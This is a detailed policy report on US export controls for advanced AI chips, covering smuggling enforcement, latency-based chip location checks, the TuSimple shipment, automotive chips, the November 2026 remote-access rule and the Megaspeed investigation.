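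BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. CNAS estimates that smugglers earned $140 million in profit from three cases that year, and could spend more than 15 times as much on smuggling as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip rules. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal 2026. CNAS argues that the increase would probably pay for itself in fines, though BIS would have to fine companies more often than it has. In February 2026 the head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

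To give BIS better information, CNAS suggests rewarding whistleblowers and requiring sellers to notify the agency whenever controlled chips change hands abroad. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that smuggling is probably more common than officials suspect. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and let only approved shipping companies carry the chips. Either plan would mean more paperwork for honest buyers, who account for most sales.

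### Help from Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

American officers cannot search warehouses or make arrests in other countries, so they depend on local governments, which enforce their own laws. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million worth of servers, which the press linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of deceiving the suppliers, not of breaking American export rules.

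Singapore's investigation has since widened to Supermicro. On November 13, 2026, its home affairs ministry complained that the company had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the United States and Taiwan.

Taiwanese investigators searched the homes of six people in their own inquiry into chip smuggling, and prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The B300, a Blackwell chip, was among the best on the market.

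Malaysia has required permits to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025, but it is less clear how well it enforces them. In an email cited in the Lui indictment, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers from the H100 order had gone on to China. BIS no longer has to rely on local checks alone because of its November 2026 license requirement.

### Measuring distance by delay

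Officials would need fewer inspectors if a chip could show where it was. CNAS proposed in 2025 that chip designers add software for this, and that BIS require buyers abroad to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and a message has to go to the chip and back:

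maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

- **The reply takes 2 milliseconds.** The chip is at most 200 kilometers from Singapore. Hainan, the large Chinese island to the north, is about 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip is not in China.
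- **The reply takes 30 milliseconds.** The chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away. That circle includes Johor, but also Shenzhen, so the test settles nothing.

A second server can help in the 30-millisecond case. If the chip also answers a server in Bangkok within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometers from Bangkok. The Chinese border is more than 800 kilometers from Bangkok, so the chip is outside China. It is not in Johor either, so BIS would have reason to ask why the company had moved it. Signals on a direct radio link can travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would increase the radius of each circle by half, but the conclusions above would still hold.

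A fast reply proves that a chip is near a server, but a slow one may only reflect a congested network or an indirect cable route. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The test therefore works best if buyers have to pass it and explain any failure. It also needs servers close to the data centers, especially near China. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not rule out that the chip is on the Chinese coast, which is less than 200 kilometers away.

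The location test has other limits. A chip that stops answering may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security. A reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, and anyone who copied the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else. Location also does not show who is using a chip, so one that is where it should be may still be doing work for a company in Beijing.

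### The Chip Security Act

Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, which negotiators accepted for the defense package, would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that their chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard.

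The words "or inventory monitoring" could allow a much weaker check. A chip that has to answer a signed challenge gives the government evidence that does not depend on the buyer's honesty, while the strength of an inventory system depends on who reports the data and who checks it. If the final text keeps that wording, BIS would probably settle those details in its own rules.

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The basic measurement is simple, and engineers have long used network delay to estimate location. The objection is stronger for a legal mandate covering hundreds of thousands of chips, because someone would have to run trusted servers near data centers around the world, and many chips may sit on networks that their owners deliberately keep offline. Tracking can also only detect diversion, so someone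 would still have to act on the results.

Nvidia's other objection concerns trust. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which would give hackers a single target for shutting down customers everywhere, but a weaker one against a location check, which doesn't need to control the chip. Foreign buyers may still dislike owning equipment that reports to an American company or government, and Chinese regulators have already used the possibility of such reporting against Nvidia.

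### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already had software that could do some of what the bill asks. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, collects data on the health, use and location of chips in a data center. It estimates location partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install it themselves, can inspect its code, and send the data to a service that Nvidia runs. The software cannot switch a chip off. It was optional at launch, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling.

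Nvidia has since made its chip-verification software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery.

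The change could make it much harder to pass an inspection with replica servers. Fleet Intelligence can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also runs on the older Hopper generation, but without that confirmation. The H100 and H200, which appear in most of the prosecutions, are Hopper chips.

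The system is also small so far, covering more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1 percent of what the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has announced no timetable for the new requirement and no penalty for customers who ignore it. It is also unclear whether the requirement applies to buyers that are not cloud companies, or to a shell company that plans to resell the chips without switching them on. To enforce the requirement against a shell company, Nvidia would have to notice that its chips had never reported in, and then refuse to sell it more.

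## Shipments to self-driving companies

In November 2023, TuSimple, a self-driving truck company in San Diego, tried to send 24 Nvidia A100 chips to Australia, which did not require a license. The Commerce Department stopped the shipment, reportedly because it was concerned that the chips would go on to China. The case is harder to judge than most of the smuggling prosecutions, in which the government alleges that chips reached China or that the defendants falsified documents to get them there.

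### TuSimple's record

When TuSimple went public in April 2021, Sun Dream, part of the Chinese technology company Sina, held 20 percent of it. That stake led to an inquiry by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee closed the inquiry in February 2022 after TuSimple signed a national security agreement. TuSimple's chief executive, Cheng Lu, called the outcome "a clean bill of health." According to FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*, the company agreed to limit access to certain data, appoint a security director and set up a board committee on security. It also pledged to keep its core American technology out of China.

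A week after making that promise, TuSimple sent a large amount of data to the Chinese truck maker Foton, according to a May 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies*. EVMagz reports that the transfers continued for up to six months, until the agreement's compliance deadline, and that CFIUS later found no formal breach.

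TuSimple settled with CFIUS in 2024 over vacant security posts and questions about transfers of intellectual property. It paid $6 million and admitted no fault. CFIUS's enforcement page describes a 2024 case with very similar facts that may be the same one, but it lists a penalty of $8.5 million and does not name the company.

### Twenty-four chips for Australia

By late 2023 TuSimple was closing its US business to focus on China, Japan and Australia. It set up an Australian subsidiary in October and handed the chips to a carrier on November 28. In January 2024 it learned that the Commerce Department had stopped the export, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Probing Self-Driving Truck Company for Export Violations, Report Says*.

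The *Journal* first reported the story on January 30. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Lu wanted the chips in China and that nobody had put the orders in writing, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. blocks shipment of 24 Nvidia AI GPUs to China*. Lu's assistant reportedly arranged the shipment with TuSimple's Chinese office. The company's lawyers had advised that it could legally send the chips to Australia but not to China.

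TuSimple (2024) replied two days later, "There is no intention by TuSimple to transfer those computer chips to China." It said the chips were spare parts that its American business no longer needed, and that they would go into servers in Australia that trained its driving software. The company expected to save more than $150,000 by shipping them instead of selling them at a discount and buying new ones in Australia. That is about $6,250 a chip, which is plausible for a product that commonly sold for $10,000 or more.

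The usual license questions give the following answers for November 2023:

| Question | Facts | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chip? | A100, above the 3A090.a thresholds | Depends on the answers below |
| Where is it going? | Australia, a close US partner | No |
| Where does the buyer have its headquarters? | San Diego | No |
| Who will use it, and for what? | TuSimple's own subsidiary, to train driving software | No |
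| Will it go on to another country? | TuSimple denied it; unnamed sources named China | Yes, if the plan was to send it to China |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calls TuSimple a Chinese company, but the headquarters test does not depend on where a company's investors or customers are. If TuSimple had moved its headquarters to China along with its business, it would have needed a license to send the same chips to Australia.

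TuSimple also said that employees in Asia, including some in China, were leading the Australian project. Those in China could have used the servers over the internet, which the 2023 rules did not forbid. The November 2026 rule on remote use would probably not have changed this, because its threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Twenty-four A100s add up to about 120,000, or 1 percent of that.

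US rules treat an export that passes through Australia on its way to China as an export to China, so the legality of the shipment depended on what TuSimple's managers meant to do with it after it arrived. The public evidence of their intent is thin. A careful exporter and a smuggler might both ask lawyers which destinations were legal. Hawley's later letter cites messages in which TuSimple staff in China asked for Nvidia chips. Those messages suggest the shipment may have been meant for China, but staff in China were also helping to run the Australian project, so they could have been asking on its behalf.

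The timing is also inconclusive. According to a Justice Department affidavit, the October 2023 rule took effect on November 17, 11 days before TuSimple handed over the chips. But exporting A100s to China had required a license since 2022. By closing routes to China through some other countries, the new rule could have made Australia more attractive to a smuggler, but it also gave an honest company a reason to check its destinations carefully.

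Commerce can hold a shipment on suspicion, while prosecutors would have to prove that someone willfully tried to break the law. A mistake would have done little harm either way. If TuSimple was telling the truth, the hold cost it about $150,000 in savings. If it was not, releasing the shipment would have given China roughly the computing power of eight H100s. Commerce could have let the chips go and inspected them in Australia, but BIS has very few officers in the region. Given the company's record with CFIUS, stopping the shipment was a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that TuSimple was smuggling.

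On May 28, 2025, Hawley (2025) asked Attorney General Pam Bondi to formally investigate possible export violations and technology transfers by TuSimple. He also asked what the Justice Department had done to prevent similar behavior at Bot Auto, a Texas company that employs former TuSimple staff, and whether CFIUS agreements are adequate for companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The department confirmed receiving the letter but would not say whether it was investigating, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Urged to Probe Chinese Self-Driving Truck Firm for Export Violations*.

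As of early December 2026, no charge or penalty over the chips had become public. TuSimple has since changed its name to CreateAI and moved into animation and video games. FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M* reports that one of CreateAI's projects is based on the science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*.

### The chip in the car

TuSimple's A100s were for training, but a self-driving company also needs chips in its vehicles. Engineers use video and other sensor data from test vehicles to train a driving model in a data center. They then install a version of the model on a computer in each vehicle, where it has to turn camera images into steering and braking decisions many times a second. The US requires a license to export most data-center chips good enough for training to China, but Chinese carmakers can buy Nvidia's driving computers without one.

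Nvidia's sales of driving computers to Chinese companies continued after the October 2023 rule. Asia Times reported soon afterward that Nvidia's Orin driving chip was "still going strong" in China. More than a dozen Chinese companies contributed to Nvidia's automotive revenue of over $1 billion a year. In January 2024, Li Auto, Great Wall Motor, Zeekr and Xiaomi announced that they would use Nvidia's driving technology (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia is working on its approach to China*). BYD and XPeng later chose Orin's successor, Thor, which uses the same Blackwell design as Nvidia's data-center chips.

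These sales rely on the exemption for chips that are not made for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia rates Orin at 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is at most 254 × 8 = 2,032, well below the limit.

Thor is much closer. Nvidia (2025) rates it at up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give a TPP of 8,000. But according to Wikipedia's *Nvidia Drive*, that rating relies on sparsity, meaning it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains that BIS does not count skipped operations. Sparsity normally doubles an Nvidia chip's rating, so Thor's TPP is probably about 4,000.

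Nvidia's classification of its Thor developer kit is consistent with that estimate. In a compliance guide, Nvidia (2025) classifies the kit under 4A994.L, a lightly controlled category, rather than 4A090, which covers computers that contain restricted AI chips.

Thor's legal status depends on the market Nvidia built it for. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centers, it would need a license to ship it to China. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 avoids the controls only if its performance density is below 1.6, which would take more than 2,500 square millimeters of silicon, almost three times the largest die a lithography machine can print.

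The exemption makes sense because Thor would be a poor substitute for a data-center chip. About four Thors match an H200's TPP, but nearly 18 are needed to match its memory bandwidth, since each Thor reads only 273 gigabytes per second. Thor also lacks the fast links that let thousands of data-center chips train a model together.

Nvidia has little room left for a faster car chip. One with 20 percent more computing power than Thor would reach the TPP limit of 4,800, and Thor is about four times as fast as its predecessor, Orin. A more powerful successor could still reach China through an exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), though the seller would have to notify BIS first. But when the 2023 rule restricted Nvidia's best gaming chip, the company released a replacement for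 China that complied with the limits.

### Driving chips designed in China

Chinese companies have also designed their own driving chips. The carmakers Nio and XPeng have each announced one, and Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame sell theirs to carmakers. US controls can still apply to a chip designed in China if a foreign factory makes it. Black Sesame said in 2024 that it relied on TSMC to make all of its driving chips.

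The foundry rule presumes that such chips are controlled data-center chips. A Chinese designer cannot rebut this by vouching for its own product, because companies headquartered in China cannot become "authorized" designers under the rule. The rule's original limit of 30 billion transistors was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. These increases would have helped carmakers, because driving chips generally use cheaper memory, but BIS tightened the rule in November 2026.

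Black Sesame finished designing its A2000, a 7-nanometer driving chip, in January 2025, the month BIS issued the foundry rule. A year later it announced that the Commerce and Defense Departments had cleared the chip for sale worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Black Sesame Says Its Self-Driving Chip Passed US Review* (2026). The company said the review took almost a year and was prompted by the chip's "ultra-high performance." Nvidia can sell Thor to the same Chinese carmakers without such a review. In this market, the rules protect Nvidia from Chinese competitors that use TSMC and give those competitors a reason to move to SMIC.

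Beijing may also push carmakers away from Nvidia. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Growing Supply Wins for Thor, But Can it Last?* (2025) lists Chinese officials' suspicions of "backdoors" in Nvidia chips among the risks to Thor's success.

### Is driving software a civilian use?

Chinese carmakers also want Nvidia's training chips, and All About Industries' *Despite boycotts* cites BYD as an example. The sales that BIS approved in 2025 and 2026 included chips for BYD and DiDi, a ride-hailing company that also develops self-driving cars. It is unclear how many of DiDi's chips were for driving software.

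The argument for allowing these shipments is that driving software is an ordinary commercial product whose main effect, if it works, is safer and cheaper transport. BIS already accepts this for the chips in cars, and Black Sesame says BIS cleared even a very powerful one designed in China. Nvidia's argument about dependence on its software also applies here. A carmaker that trains on Nvidia chips has good reason to put Nvidia chips in its cars, and one that trains on Huawei chips may also buy its driving computers from Huawei.

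Opponents doubt that the civilian label means much in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that introduced the first AI chip controls, cited China's military-civil fusion strategy. The bureau's January 2025 foundry rule listed autonomous weapons among the military uses of advanced AI. Software that navigates a truck along a road could also help an unmanned military vehicle. Lu made a related point in 2022, when TuSimple agreed to keep its technology out of China. He said that countries want to keep core technologies at home and that self-driving was "no different than semiconductors or other artificial intelligence applications."

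Security experts told Fortune (2024) that the data Chinese self-driving cars collect on American roads could serve purposes from mass surveillance to war planning. The federal and state officials who oversee the tests acknowledged that they did not monitor what data the cars collected. The concern is serious, but chip controls would do little to address it, because the cars can record streets regardless of which chips their owners use for training.

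Chip controls also do little to keep driving computers out of military vehicles, since chips below the thresholds can do that job. The controls matter more for training chips, because an H200 that trains driving software this month can train a cyberattack model the next. A license to export chips for training driving software therefore relies on the buyer to use them as promised, and BIS has had trouble checking that in China.

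The size of an order is a more reliable safeguard for BIS than its stated purpose. If all the chips were as powerful as an H200, the 4,000 that BIS approved for BYD would need about two years to train a model with 10^26 operations, while DiDi's 99,780 could train three such models at the same time in three months.

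## Chinese use of AI chips in data centers abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import the chips it wants can still use them in another country. Suppose a Beijing company wants 1,000 Blackwells. It can set up a subsidiary in Singapore that buys the chips and installs them in a Malaysian data center, or it can rent access to 1,000 Blackwells that a Malaysian company already owns. Either way, its engineers log in from Beijing and no chip enters China.

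US rules have treated selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary differently from renting chips to a Chinese company, though news reports often describe both as one loophole. Such sales have required a license since November 2023. On the usual reading of the rules, rentals did not require one until November 2026.

### Chips bought by foreign subsidiaries

The 2023 rule applies based on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore company with a Beijing parent counts as Chinese wherever it puts the chips.

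In January 2025 the AI Diffusion framework moved this requirement for the most powerful chips, those in class 3A090.a, into a section that required licenses worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, which left companies unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS answered a year later, on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said that the requirement still applied because it predated the framework, and that it had stopped enforcing only what the framework added. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing chips, "until further notice from BIS."

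Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun circulating in Washington. The memo alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that Trump officials disagreed about whether their policy had created a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

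BIS has the better legal argument. At the time of the May 2025 announcement, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported that BIS had announced no change to the earlier controls, including those on companies with Chinese parents. The framework also left the license requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips unchanged, so under the opposite reading a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would, oddly, have needed a license for those chips but not for a Blackwell.

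But the agency caused the confusion by telling its officers not to enforce the framework, which by then contained the requirement. That left exporters unsure whether the older controls still applied (CM Trade Law, 2026). Tech Times reports a gap of nearly 18 months, but only about 12 and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that subsidiaries bought in that time. Nvidia sold $4.55 billion of products to customers with Chinese headquarters from February to April 2026. That total may include data-center chips for use abroad, but it also covers gaming cards, car computers and Nvidia's other products.

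### Why renting was different

Export rules cover goods, software and technical knowledge that move from one country or person to another. A company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these: the customer sends in data and instructions and gets results back, while the chips stay where they are. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that this service was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

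The 2023 rule was ambiguous because it covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In May 2025 the agency directly addressed renting but did not forbid it. It said that supplying chips to a data center that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might be used for weapons programs or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List, Mondaq reports. A seller can still supply the chips if it gets satisfactory answers about the red flag.

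The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. Kasanmascheff reports that it would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled equipment if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill has not become law and is not one of the three chip bills in the 2026 defense package, although the negotiated AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote use.

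### What Chinese companies have rented

Rented chips may be China's largest single source of AI computing power, according to a ChinaTalk estimate. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips after the United States tightened controls on exports to China, National Law Review reports. This is consistent with a large rental business, but smugglers used the same countries, so import figures do not distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

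Evidence about particular companies is mostly secondhand. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 15, 2026, citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Moonshot's account to Reuters is more direct because the company described its own dependence on rented chips.

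*The New York Times* reported that a Malaysian data center called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. The newspaper expects it to serve a large Chinese technology company. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The *Times* also alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales to China.

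Until November 2026, reports like these described a business that most companies considered legal, so they are not in themselves evidence of evasion.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on November 16, 2026, to bring limits on remote use of chips into line with the limits on shipping them. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the agency considers public comments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act. The administration had resisted further limits on foreign access before the Nvidia scandal, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

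The rule regulates the rental business indirectly, through licenses for chips and servers, which BIS clearly has the power to control. A seller needs a license if it knows that the hardware is going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

The requirement also applies after the sale. If a Malaysian operator that has served local banks starts renting the same chips to a Chinese company and exceeds the limit, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Foreign data centers run by American cloud companies are not exempt. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because their chips were never exported, so a Chinese company could in principle rent capacity in Texas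 that would need a license in Malaysia.

BIS requires licenses for data centers that provide "significant" computing power. WilmerHale notes that the agency did not specifically define the word but appears to mean anything above 12 million TPP. By National Law Review's count, it takes 758 H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed that. The threshold applies to Chinese companies' combined access at one data center, or across several that operate as a unit.

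The limit makes very large training runs impractical but leaves room for smaller jobs. At 40 percent of peak speed, 757 H200s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run trained models for its users.

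A201 would be far above the limit. Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs $40,000. At that price, $300 million would buy 7,500 of them, more than 30 times the limit.

BIS will judge applications case by case. Its policy on purchases is stricter. A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

The rule exempts data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This would let a Chinese social media company rent thousands of chips to choose videos for its users. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, but the same chips could train a language model, so the effectiveness of this limit depends on whether anyone checks how the chips are used.

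**Identifying customers.** BIS now expects a chip seller to obtain evidence of the data center's checks on its customers, including whether companies from embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

That presumption addresses a weakness in the older rules, under which a company that asked few questions could face less legal risk than one that investigated. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the requirement also covers chips that a customer uses to train models for a Chinese company.

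**Past rentals.** BIS also maintains that some rentals have needed a license since 2023. In its view, a chip is exported "for" a Chinese company if that company has remote use of more than half of the data center's computing power. The agency tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and in May 2025 it called training AI models for Chinese companies a red flag, which would be an odd label for something that already required a license. BIS can answer that the 2009 opinion concerned the rental service, while the 2023 rule concerned the earlier shipment of chips to the data center. That distinction is coherent, but companies had little way of knowing that BIS would draw the line at 50 percent. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions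 about past deployments "significant but contestable."

Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator that met this condition could still need a license. For example, an operator that had 10,000 H200s and rented 40 percent of them to Chinese companies would be providing about 63 million TPP, five times the limit.

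### Five countries and the effective dates

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. When BIS reviews an application, it will consider US security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

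Buyers that are based in the US or have an American parent company don't need a license if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. Exports to most Middle Eastern countries already needed licenses under the earlier rules, so this probably restores an old requirement that the AI Diffusion framework had absorbed.

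The *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, published the rule on November 19, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), and it took effect that day. Tom's Hardware reported that it would take effect 90 days after the announcement, but that period applies only to data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
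| November 15, 2026 | Date on BIS's announcement |
| November 16, 2026 | BIS makes the text public |
| November 19, 2026 | Rule takes effect |
| December 19, 2026 | Shipments already on their way must be complete |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit need a license to continue |

The February deadline is the rule's weakest point legally. These data centers already have their chips and would not change how they use them, so it is unclear what export or transfer the license would authorize. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition involved. BIS warns only that operators without a license will "face future export restrictions," which could still seriously threaten a company that needs new chips every year or two.

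### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company with facilities in Malaysia, could involve smuggling, Chinese ownership or chip rental. If Megaspeed sent chips on to China without a license, that was diversion. If it had a Chinese parent, its suppliers needed licenses from November 2023 on. If it only rented out chips in Malaysia, prosecutors would have to rely on the 50 percent test, which BIS spelled out years after issuing the rule it interprets.

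The US government has not said which of these it suspects. In a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this account:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring found signs of possible chip diversion.
- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
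- After that, Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments announced no charges. They also did not name the items or regulations involved, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The departments did not explain why BIS never put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia's "no sell" list is a company policy, while a listing would have required every supplier, including server makers and resellers, to get a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months but that "Commerce has the pen," according to the conservative site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Megaspeed kept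 buying chips after June 2025, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, *The New York Times* also reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. According to RedState, the lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025 after they had declined a meeting, and the Justice Department later asked them to pause. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. Investigators often step back when prosecutors take over a case, so the order of events does not show that Teter caused the pause.

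Jensen Huang's acknowledged affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, bears on export policy because he had personally lobbied Trump to loosen limits on sales to China. NPR reports that nobody knows whether she influenced his lobbying. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have not concluded whether she was a spy, according to a CNN report cited by MeriTalk.

The political effect is clearer. BIS released its rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned. Kasanmascheff reports that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, used the decision that day to argue for congressional action on chip exports.

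### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies have until January 19 to comment on the rule, and most of the detailed public criticism so far has come from law firms that advise them and their suppliers. One of these firms, WilmerHale, doubts that the 2018 export control statute lets BIS regulate every part of the rental business, especially since the agency had asked Congress for that power. BIS's authority is clearest when a license covers a new shipment of chips. If a court ruled that BIS lacked authority over the rest, the Remote Access Security Act could supply it.

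Critics also object to the low threshold. The AI Diffusion framework, which the administration called too burdensome, would have let sellers ship each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. The two figures measure different things, because the older allowance applied to any customer in most countries, while the new limit counts only access by companies from embargoed countries. A data center with no such customers can grow to any size, but it still has to prove who its customers are.

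Operators with several sites must also decide whether their data centers count as "linked." Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so would cost money and leave some machines idle when demand shifts.

The governments of the five countries do not appear to have campaigned publicly against the rule, although US partners had protested the AI Diffusion framework. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

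The five governments have grounds for complaint. American-owned data centers can import chips without a license while local competitors must apply for one, which gives American companies an advantage in a growing industry. The choice of countries is also open to question. The four Southeast Asian countries were named among the top importers of AI chips, but Brazil was not. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, compliance costs, and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule.

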